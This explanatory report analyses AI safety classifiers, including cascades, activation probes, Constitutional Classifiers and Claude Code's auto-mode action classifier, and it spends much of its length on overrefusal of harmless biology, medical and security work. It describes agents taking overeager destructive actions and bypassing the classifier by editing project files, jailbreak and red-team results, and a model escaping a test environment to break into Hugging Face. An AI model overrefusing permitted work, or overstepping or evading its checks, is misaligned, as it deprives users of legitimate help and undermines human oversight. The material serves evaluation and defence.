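When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it added a way to spend more time checking suspicious answers without delaying the others. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), classifiers for higher-risk uses examine the internal activity of Sol, the most capable of the release's three models, and Terra, a cheaper one, while they write. If that activity suggests that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether the content is actually harmful. The answer then resumes or stops for good.

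In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user sees a message that the request needs additional safety checks and may take longer. If the check blocks the answer, the user sees "This content can't be shown." While waiting, the user may get the option to retry with Luna, which is faster but less capable and doesn't have this additional check. OpenAI runs another real-time monitor on all three models, including Luna.

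Anthropic's apps automatically switched flagged Fable 5 requests to a weaker model, without making the user wait for a second check, whereas OpenAI leaves the choice to the user. Someone with a harmless question can wait and, if the second check clears it, get Sol's full answer. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards create friction for harmless users and presents the retry option as a way to reduce it.

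The additional check may also run temporarily on every request an account makes to Sol or Terra, whatever the subject, if the account sends many cybersecurity or biology requests that OpenAI's systems identify as potentially risky. A security engineer who analyses malware in the morning might then have to wait for a check on a spreadsheet formula in the afternoon. This period has no fixed length, and new flagged requests can extend it. Users can report a mistake, but their feedback doesn't immediately remove the account-level check. The extra delay is therefore likely to mostly affect people whose legitimate work resembles misuse.

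### When the verdict is late

Even a fast check is sometimes late. Uber load-tested the classifier at 50 requests a second on one processor. Half the calls finished within about 25 milliseconds and 90% within 61, but slightly more than 1% took longer than 100. With a strict 100-millisecond deadline, Uber would have to decide what to do with those requests.

It could block them, which engineers call failing closed. Slightly more than 1% of all requests would then fail regardless of their content. That is over 20 times the 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured for Anthropic's classifiers, and nearly all the people affected would be legitimate users. Blocking makes more sense when a mistake could seriously hurt someone else. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises developers to fail closed if an agent can take sensitive cybersecurity actions and the system that reviews those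 actions is unavailable.

Allowing a request when its check doesn't finish in time, known as failing open, avoids refusing legitimate users but shifts the risk to anyone a harmful answer or action might hurt. It also gives attackers a reason to look for requests that take a long time to check. With Microsoft's Asynchronous Filter, every answer carries some of this risk, and the developer has to remove harmful text that has already appeared.

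If the system waits, the user has to wait too. At Uber, the delay would usually be a few milliseconds, so waiting is clearly better than blocking 1% of requests. Waiting is harder to justify when the check takes several seconds and an agent needs it 200 times. It also works only if nothing happens in the meantime, and a robot arm already moving toward a person gets closer while the check runs.

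## How a cheap first check and a slower second check work together

A company can use a cascade, in which a fast check examines all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to a slower, better one. For example, OpenAI's additional check for GPT-5.6 pauses an answer only when a quick look at the model's internal activity suggests harm. Viola and Jones described an earlier cascade in their 2001 paper, *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*. It used a series of simple classifiers to find rare things quickly, such as faces in images. Most parts of an image contain no face, so the early classifiers can discard them and leave little work for the later ones.

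### The arithmetic of a cascade

Let c1 be the cost of running the first stage on one case, c2 the cost of the second stage, and q the share of cases that the first stage passes on, or escalates. Then:

average cost = c1 + q × c2

If the second stage costs 20 times as much as the first and receives 8.5% of cases, the average cost per case is 1 + 0.085 × 20 = 2.7 units, compared with 20 for running the second stage on everything. *CT0* (2026), a paper about a cybersecurity model, shows that the cascade is cheaper than the second stage alone as long as q, the share of cases sent to the second stage, is below 1 − c1/c2, where c1 and c2 are the costs of the first and second stages. That limit is 95% in this example, so the first stage can raise many false alarms before the cascade stops saving money.

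In the simplest cascade, the system blocks a request only if both stages flag it, so the rates multiply:

recall = r1 × r2

false positive rate = f1 × f2

Here r1 and f1 are the first stage's recall and false positive rate. The second stage's rates, r2 and f2, cover only the cases that the first stage passes on. Suppose that, of the million requests in the earlier example, the first stage flags 98% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones:

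| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Users send | 100 | 999,900 |
| First stage passes on | 98 | 49,995 |
| Second stage blocks | 95 | 500 |

On its own, the first stage would wrongly block about 50,000 requests. The second stage receives the 5% of harmless requests that the first stage flags and wrongly blocks 1% of them, so the cascade's false positive rate is 5% × 1% = 0.05%. The cascade's recall is 95%. If the second stage uses 20 times as much compute per request as the first, the cascade uses about twice as much compute per request, on average, as the first stage alone.

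The cascade can't have higher recall than its first stage, because the second stage never receives the two harmful requests that the first one missed. Developers therefore set a low threshold for the first stage and accept many false alarms. Each added stage can miss more harmful cases, so ten stages that each keep 99% of the harmful cases they receive will together keep only about 90%.

The benefit also depends on the two stages making different mistakes. Suppose the second check alone would wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, and the first stage flags 5% of harmless requests, including all of that 1%. The second check then blocks 20% of the harmless requests it receives, so the cascade's false positive rate is 5% × 20% = 1%, the same as using the second check alone. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on AI systems that test networks for weaknesses, calls two stages that use the same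 model with different prompts "one detector with extra latency" because they tend to make the same mistakes.

Some cascades escalate only the cases with mid-range scores and let the first stage decide the rest. In one of the tests in *CT0*, escalating every case with a score between 0.3 and 0.7 sent 15% of cases to the slower method, and the fast method's accuracy on the remaining 85% was 99.6%, up from 94.8%. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) found that a wider band costs more but misses less harm. The width also has to suit the threshold. For toxic language, the paper's threshold was 0.15, so a margin of 0.15 on either side covered every score from 0 to 0.30 and escalated most of the samples. This design also lets the first stage block high-scoring requests, so a harmless request that the fast check confidently misjudges gets no second check.

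### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content to allow and which to block. In the 2025 version, one classifier read the user's prompt and another read the model's answer as it streamed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the two classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. But they required 23.7% more computation and increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

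The January 2026 version, Constitutional Classifiers++, is a cascade. Cunningham and colleagues built it in three steps and tested the system after each one.

They began by replacing the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together. An answer can look harmless by itself but be harmful as a reply to a particular question, and a check that reads only the answer will miss this. The exchange classifier first assesses the prompt, then each new batch of tokens in the answer, with the prompt as context. The exchange classifier took 50% more computation than the older design because a larger model now had to read the answers.

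The researchers next put a smaller classifier, about a third of the size, in front of the large one. A flag from the small classifier led to a second check instead of a refusal, so they could set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. It escalated about 10% of traffic. If the first stage uses 1 unit of computation and the second uses 3, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it, the same share the paper reports. The whole system used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier. However, newer models and more efficient software had already cut the second-stage classifier's computation by a factor of three, so the cascade itself contributed a factor of only about 1.8.

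Most of the remaining cost was in the first stage, so the researchers replaced it with a linear probe. As a language model writes, it computes activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

In this formula, a is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe adds little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

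Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion about its own models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes outperformed language models used as classifiers and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Sending the 8% of cases where the probe was uncertain to a language model reduced errors further, although the error bars were wide.

Anthropic's training method reduces wrong blocks in two ways. It averages the probe's score over 16 tokens, so one odd word is less likely to trigger a flag. It also penalises confident false alarms heavily, because a single flag blocks the rest of the answer. Even so, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

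In the final system, the probe doesn't decide alone when it raises a flag. If its score passes a threshold, the system runs a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

These are the raw scores, before σ turns them into probabilities, so a positive score means harm is more likely than not. Suppose the threshold for blocking is zero and the probe's score is 2. If the classifier's score is −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7 and the answer continues. If the classifier's score is −1, the final score is 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65 and the system blocks the answer, even though the classifier rated it probably harmless.

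Combining the scores works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from attempted jailbreaks, their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's also stopped more attacks than using either alone.

Cunningham and colleagues compare all four systems. Computation is relative to the 2025 design, and a serious vulnerability is an attack that got harmful detail on more than five of eight test questions:

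| System | Computation | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

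The final system used by far the least compute. During a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, its probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system refused 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared roughly 99 of every 100 exchanges it received. If the probe had blocked everything it flagged, the refusal rate would have been over 100 times higher.

Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, according to the table, which uses the same measure throughout. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, but it gets that figure by comparing the share of all queries that the new system flagged (0.05%) with the increase in refusals after the company added its first classifiers (0.38%). The final system also refused slightly more than the two-stage cascade without a probe. The systems protected different Claude models with different traffic, so such small gaps may have little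 to do with the classifiers.

The evidence on attacks is also limited, because the testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the rewards and some of the test questions between rounds. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, which work on most questions in a field, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. The table is strong evidence that the final system needs less computing power, and weaker evidence that it is harder to break.

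### The two-stage check in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode uses a cascade to judge actions. Auto mode has been the default starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Many actions never reach the classifier. Auto mode lets the agent read and search files, because this changes nothing. It also allows edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and undo with version control (a record of earlier versions). Users can add narrow rules, such as one allowing a tool that tidies code, but auto mode suspends broad rules that would let the agent run any command. The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and tasks that the agent hands to other agents.

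The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the output because a web page or file may contain instructions from an attacker. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or made it up. When Anthropic tested other combinations of text, the classifier did worse with everything included on overeager actions, those that go beyond what the user authorised. With only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

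The first stage outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to "err on the side of blocking." If the output is yes, the second stage receives the same text with a different final instruction, to reason carefully. The system can reuse most of the first stage's work on the shared text, so the extra time is mainly spent generating the reasoning. If the second stage also blocks, the agent receives the reason and can try another approach.

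Anthropic tested the check on three sets of actions:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positives on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the first stage alone would block 850, while the full check would block 40. But the second stage also cleared some dangerous actions, including about one in nine of the overeager actions it received. The first stage caught 93.4% of the overeager actions and the full check caught 83%, so the second stage's recall was 89% (83 / 93.4).

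Both stages use the same model with different instructions, a design that *Agentic Security* warns against, but here the second stage clearly helps. Overeager actions are about 11 times as likely as harmless ones to be flagged by the first stage, and about 200 times as likely to be blocked by the full check. If the second stage had repeated the first one's mistakes, the ratio would have stayed at 11. Written reasoning apparently corrects many errors the model makes when it has to answer in one word.

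With only 52 overeager actions, the miss rate is very uncertain. A rate of 17% corresponds to 9 misses. For a measured rate p from n cases, Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 9 misses out of 52, the interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of misses out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs. Three misses would give an interval of about 2% to 16%, and four would give about 3% to 18%. We can still be confident that the second stage raises the miss rate, because it can only clear actions that the first stage flagged, but the size of the increase is uncertain because the sample is small.

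By contrast, the same formula gives a range of 0.3% to 0.5% for the false positive rate. A company has plenty of harmless actions to measure, but it has to wait for an agent to try something dangerous and for somebody to notice. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee rejected the action or a later review flagged it. Overeager actions that nobody noticed aren't in the sample, and the classifier might also be more likely to miss them.

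In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. The request permits the cleanup but doesn't clearly permit overwriting the history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

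### A stress test on ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on exactly this kind of request. They wrote 128 prompts asking the agent to delete old branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or delete stored files. The prompts varied in how vague they were, how many things they might cover and whether a mistake would affect shared systems. For each prompt, a fixed rule determined which items the user had authorised the agent to change. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something:

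| | All 253 actions | 160 actions the classifier judged | 93 file edits it never received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe actions blocked | 22 of 111 (19.8%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) | 0 of 42 |
| Unsafe actions allowed | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 51 of 51 |

These rates are far worse than Anthropic's, partly because more than a third of the actions bypassed the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the project file that listed them. Auto mode exempts edits inside the project from the classifier, so it allowed them all. In ordinary programming, a user can usually reverse such an edit. The exemption is riskier when project files control running systems, because an edit can then have the same effect as a dangerous command.

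The classifier still missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it judged. Ji and colleagues had deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised items side by side, such as jobs with almost identical names but different owners. The classifier would often need the output of the agent's earlier searches to tell them apart, but Anthropic withholds that output from it. The harmless actions were also difficult because nearly every one in the stress test closely resembled an unsafe action, whereas most of Anthropic's 10,000 real actions were probably routine and easy to clear.

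The classifier was also stricter with requests about high-impact systems. For these, auto mode blocked 34.8% of safe actions and missed 74.7% of unsafe ones, compared with 9.2% and 88.1% for low-impact systems. This looks more like a stricter threshold than a better understanding of what the user had authorised. Some of the wrong blocks were repeats, because the agent retried blocked commands and the researchers counted each attempt.

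Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, since the two tests cover different workloads. They tested auto mode as it stood in April 2026, using one Claude model in an artificial environment. Another language model labelled the actions, and a human reviewer agreed with it on 44 of 50. The finding that auto mode misses 81% of dangerous actions therefore may not hold in normal use, but the study does show that a false positive rate can be low on average and very high on ambiguous work.

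Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work, after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the check with synthetic attacks. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had no access to, the new version caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The announcement doesn't give a new false positive rate, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better information rather than stricter decisions. In a separate study of human approval, the classifier blocked 89% of clearly dangerous planted commands.

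### What a second stage can't fix

More reasoning doesn't help if both stages lack the information they need. For example, the command "make clean" runs whatever cleaning instructions a project contains, which might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. For *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

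Auto mode, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as its classifier model, blocked only 3.9% of the safe twins, but 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Wu and colleagues also tested a stricter approver, a language model that read the full conversation and decided whether to allow each command. These are its results with different kinds of additional information:

| Information given to the approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
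|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

For the last row, the system ran each command in an isolated environment, gave the approver a short report of what had changed, and undid the changes if the approver blocked the command. Predicting the effects reduced harm but didn't reduce wrong blocks of the safe twins, because the model still couldn't be sure what the tool would do. Showing the approver the actual effects nearly eliminated wrong blocks. However, malicious code could detect the test environment and delay its harmful actions, and the system can't undo anything that has already reached another computer.

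The typical approval took 3.2 seconds, and the isolated environment added about 0.5 seconds to each allowed command. Over 200 commands, that comes to about 12 minutes. A developer could save time by using this method only as the second stage of a cascade. If a text-based first stage escalated 8.5% of commands, the delay would fall to about a minute. But many of the dangerous commands in this test looked routine, so the first stage would probably allow them without sending them to the second. It would be safer to escalate every command that runs unfamiliar code, even if its text looks harmless.

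A cascade can be fast on average but slow for the cases it escalates. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a fast judge backed by GPT-6 for comparing pairs of answers. On one set of questions, the fast judge took 0.18 seconds and GPT-6 took 2.18. With 12% of pairs escalated to GPT-6, the average was 0.45 seconds, but an escalated pair would have taken about 2.4 seconds because it went through both judges. On another set, escalating every pair took 3.28 seconds, compared with 3.08 for GPT-6 alone.

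In a safety check, legitimate users do nearly all of this waiting. In the million-request example, 49,995 of the 50,093 escalated requests are harmless. Errors cluster by topic, so the same people may wait repeatedly. A vaccine researcher, for example, could eventually get every answer but wait noticeably longer than other users.

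## What a wrong block costs and why published rates disagree

A user can lose a few seconds or a whole night's work to a wrong block, depending on what the system does next. Published rates rarely reflect that difference. They also measure different things, which is why the figures for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 ranged from under 5% to nearly 100%.

### What can follow a block

| What follows | Example | What a harmless user loses |
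|---|---|---|
| Delay | OpenAI's additional check on GPT-5.6 | Waiting time |
| Denial returned to the agent | Claude Code's auto mode | Usually one retry |
| Fallback | Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps | The difference between two models' answers |
| Question to a human | Auto mode after repeated denials | Time until somebody responds |
| Refusal | Fable 5's programming interface with no fallback set up | The answer |
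| Stopped session | Auto mode running unattended | The rest of the job |

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the denial and an instruction to find a safer path and not to route around the block. Anthropic calls this "deny and continue". A job of 200 checked actions would have 0.8 wrong blocks on average, which would add only 16 seconds if each retry takes 20 seconds. If a single wrong block ended the session, more than half of such jobs would never finish.

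Anthropic set a limit of three denials in a row or 20 in total in case a compromised or overeager agent keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. If the user is at the computer, reaching the limit causes a short interruption. But an agent running from a script has nobody to ask, so the system ends the process instead. A user who leaves such a job running overnight may find in the morning that it stopped after ten minutes.

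A refusal can do more damage when several agents work together, because a hard error in one agent can halt the parent session that delegated work to it. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small independent probe, used a script to send questions to Fable 5 through Claude Code. Claude Code was supposed to switch flagged requests to Opus 4.8 automatically, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, but the probe got a hard error about an apparent violation of Anthropic's usage policy. The check blocked 8 of the probe's 15 college medicine questions. If an agent gave one such question to each of five helpers and the errors were independent, all five would get through only about 2% of the time.

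When a blocked request falls back to a weaker model, the user still gets an answer. For "What is protein?" that answer is probably just as good, but the loss may be larger on difficult work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the switch may not explain the whole gap.

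Anthropic argues that a fallback is a far better experience than an outright refusal. Anyone who would otherwise have had only Opus 4.8 loses little from it. But rerouted requests still count towards the bill, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. Claude Code also recorded the switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so people running automated tests had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

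A block wastes more work when it comes late. The biology software company LatchBio tested Fable 5.1, the September 2026 version, on its own benchmarks. *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that most refusals outside the biosecurity tests came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median run of this kind, the model had produced about 1,900 tokens and run four commands before the refusal. LatchBio recommends setting up a fallback so that the work isn't lost.

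Anthropic had also planned safeguards that would make Fable 5's answers less effective when users asked for help developing frontier language models (system card, quoted in Willison, 2026). Fable 5 would neither tell users about this nor hand the request to another model. A user who doesn't know about a block can't rephrase the request, report the mistake or go elsewhere, and may rely on a bad answer. After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic replaced this plan with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8.

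### Why the rates for Fable 5 disagree

Complaints about Fable 5 spread within a day of its release. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported that customers were getting refusals to harmless questions. Complaints show that a problem exists, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many requests went through. Several organisations did publish rates, each with a different denominator:

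| Source | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions with any fallback | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks with a fallback, across ten tests | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks that the safeguards interrupted | About 35% |
| Independent probe | Academic questions blocked | 36% (43 of 120) |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions refused | Nearly 100% |

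Anthropic based its figure on early data from real sessions, which makes it the best guide to what an average user experienced. But a session can contain many requests, so the figure doesn't give the rate per request. Suppose each session has 20 requests and 5% of sessions include a fallback. The rate per request is 0.25% if each affected session has one fallback, and 5% if the check flags every request in those sessions. The figure also includes any correct blocks, so it isn't a false positive rate.

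The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) worked with Anthropic to test Fable 5 before launch, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. It counted tasks instead of sessions. Most fallbacks came on science questions. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 2% on GDPval-AA, a test of practical work tasks. The 8% average across the index therefore depends on how many science questions it contains. A company that mainly writes contracts could expect fewer fallbacks than that average, and a chemistry department could expect more.

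Vals AI, which also runs benchmarks, is the source of the highest figure, but the wording "nearly 100 percent" comes from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports only a high refusal rate, especially on biology and cybersecurity questions, and gives no count. Its scores allow a rough check. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. The 37.6-point difference is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. If Opus 4.8 got about 93% of the refused questions right, Fable 5 refused roughly 40% of the test.

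The same change in scoring dropped Fable 5 from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond, but lowered its result on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A reader who saw only the index would conclude that refusals hardly mattered.

The independent probe used the first 15 multiple-choice questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge. Each question required only the letter of the answer. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, which suggests that the blocks came from Fable 5's safeguards and not from the testing software.

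| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The write-up stresses that high-school biology questions were blocked more often than virology questions, but 15 questions per subject are too few to establish that. The 95% Wilson intervals for the block rates overlap, at 80% to 100% for high-school biology and 48% to 89% for virology. The probe also used only the first 15 questions in each subject, which may not be representative, and it measured the check at only one moment.

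The probe found no blocks on computer security, whereas Vals AI reported many refusals on cybersecurity. These results may be consistent, because the probe asked for facts, while Terminal-Bench 2.1, one of the benchmarks Vals AI lists as affected, makes the model carry out tasks on a computer. Anthropic designed its cybersecurity classifiers to stop exploitation and other offensive work. "Cybersecurity questions" can therefore mean requests the check almost always allows or requests it often blocks.

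The probe's overall figure of 36% depends on the mix of subjects it tested. The check blocked 43 of the 60 questions in biology, virology, chemistry and medicine, or 72%, and none of the other 60. If 3% of real requests resembled the first group and the rest resembled the second, the same check would block 2.2% of requests. A check can therefore block fewer than 5% of requests on average and still block every question on school biology.

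The software around a model can change how often it refuses the same questions. LatchBio ran Fable 5.1 in two harnesses, which are programs that supply a model with instructions and tools. On one biology benchmark, the model refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. But with the earlier model Opus 5, Claude Code produced more refusals than Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity. The text that each harness adds may affect the classifier, though LatchBio doesn't establish the cause.

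Rates for Fable 5.1 also differ widely depending on the denominator. Artificial Analysis found that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens across its index. LatchBio got answers to only 7 of 100 tasks on one of its drug-development benchmarks and to none of its long tasks. Anthropic had already changed the safeguards to produce fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch.

### Who pays for the average

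*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, describes Fable 5 as very obviously the best model and reports that it answered all the reviewer's questions well. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) comes to the opposite conclusion. Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program for measuring gene activity, and wanted to rewrite it in another programming language. Earlier Claude models had helped with similar conversions, but when Patro wrote a detailed plan with testing instructions for this one, the safety check immediately flagged it and offered Opus 4.8. The classifier may have reacted to the program's connection to genetics, even though the task was to translate code.

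Both experiences fit an average below 5%, because how often people are blocked depends on their job. For example, by the system card's estimate, the hidden safeguard affected about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, the safeguard would have weakened at least 30% of their answers. The share would be lower if they were heavy users, as AI developers probably are, but still many times 0.03%.

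Clinicians face a similar problem because ordinary medicine uses the vocabulary of biology and chemistry. When Anthropic loosened the biology check in August, it said users would see far fewer fallbacks on questions about symptoms and lab results, and healthcare professionals would get more help with clinical tasks. Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, since requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design went to another model. LatchBio later found that Fable 5.1 never refused tasks about zebrafish or mice but did refuse some work of possible clinical value, such as assessing how a patient's genetic variants affect their response to a drug.

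For security staff, the main harm from a refusal may be delay. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes a case from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had removed the model's safeguards for the test. Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual cloud model, which refused the forensic request. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), delayed the company's response. Bianco argues that most organisations couldn't have switched so quickly, and that attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse.

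Bianco writes for Talos, Cisco's security research group. Talos sells incident-response services, so it has a commercial interest in persuading companies that their defences are inadequate. Bianco doesn't say how long the delay lasted or whether it made the damage worse, and gives no refusal rate for security work in general, but recommends that security teams measure their own. The Hugging Face case is good evidence that a refusal can obstruct an emergency response, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

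Emergencies also affect where a company should set its threshold. Suppose a wrong block costs an incident responder 100 times as much as it costs a student, while a miss costs the same in both cases and far more than either block. By the cost formula, the check should block the responder's request only if its probability of harm is about 100 times the level that would justify blocking the student's. A single threshold based on the average user is too strict for the responder. A company can set a separate threshold for responders only if it can tell who is asking, because an attacker in the middle of a break-in would also claim to be investigating it.

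### How users react to refusals

Some of the cost is frustration, which researchers have measured through votes and surveys. Pasch (2025) analyzed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one, and found that refusals on ethical grounds won less often than ordinary answers or refusals for technical reasons. The penalty was smaller when the request was highly sensitive or the refusal was detailed and tailored to the request. Voters often compare a refusal with an answer that did what they asked, which may make the refusal look worse than it would alone. People with harmful requests also vote, and they have a reason to vote against correct refusals.

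*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) compared reactions to genuine answers, refusals and hallucinations (confident answers that the model made up). Participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, then hallucinations, then refusals, so a company that aimed only for satisfaction could end up replacing honest refusals with false answers. Refusals didn't significantly change how people rated the other answers. When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but overall satisfaction remained below that of a group that got no refusals. People might react differently to a notice that treats their question as a possible danger.

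The wording of a refusal seems to matter more to people than whether the user deserved it. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way the model responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in people's ratings of how ethically appropriate the response was, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04%. If people judge the refusal of a harmless request much as they judge the refusal of a harmful one, a company can't use their ratings to identify which of its blocks were mistakes.

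*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) summarises research which found that users generally prefer refusals that explain the reason and offer an alternative. Fable 5's visible fallback provides a notice and another model's answer, so it should annoy users less than a bare refusal, though it doesn't help much if they were paying to use the stronger model.

### What overrefusal test sets can measure

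Researchers also measure overrefusal with fixed sets of harmless prompts. XSTest, from 2023, has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. It adds 200 unsafe prompts so that a model can't get a perfect score by answering everything. OR-Bench, from 2024, used language models to generate about 80,000 prompts that seem harmful but aren't.

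These older tests are nearly saturated, meaning that current models have little room left to improve on them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found this after giving six models 7,664 prompts from ten public collections, including 5,914 harmless prompts from overrefusal tests. A saturated test can still show that a new model is much worse, but it can't rank good models or show that they rarely refuse harmless requests in real use.

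Fable 5's system card, for example, reports very low overrefusal on prompts about Anthropic's usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. The model itself may well have refused that rarely, but the separate classifiers were still blocking school biology. A test made of prompts with alarming words would also miss this problem, because a biology question about giraffes contains no such words.

*RefusalBench* (2026) compares 19 models on 141 prompts about biological research, a field where wrong blocks are common. It also counts a refusal when the company hosting a model filters out a prompt, so its results include some checks outside the model. The researchers ran a separate set of 15 prompts that a model should refuse, five times each on every model. This set is needed because a low refusal rate on the other prompts may come from good judgement or from having no safeguards. Fifteen prompts are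 enough to expose a model that refuses nothing, but too few to measure small differences in recall.

Test sets are most useful for comparing two versions of a check on the same prompts. Researchers have already labeled which prompts are harmless, so they can calculate a false positive rate directly. Live traffic has no such labels, so someone has to review a sample of blocked requests to find out how many were mistakes.

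A refusal rate from a test set doesn't apply to live traffic. Test writers choose prompts that are likely to trigger refusals, so refusals are usually more common than in ordinary use. But a test made of short prompts with no history will miss the blocks that LatchBio saw, many of which came after the model had opened a data file. A test also gives each prompt the same weight, no matter how often people would ask it.

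### What a useful published figure would contain

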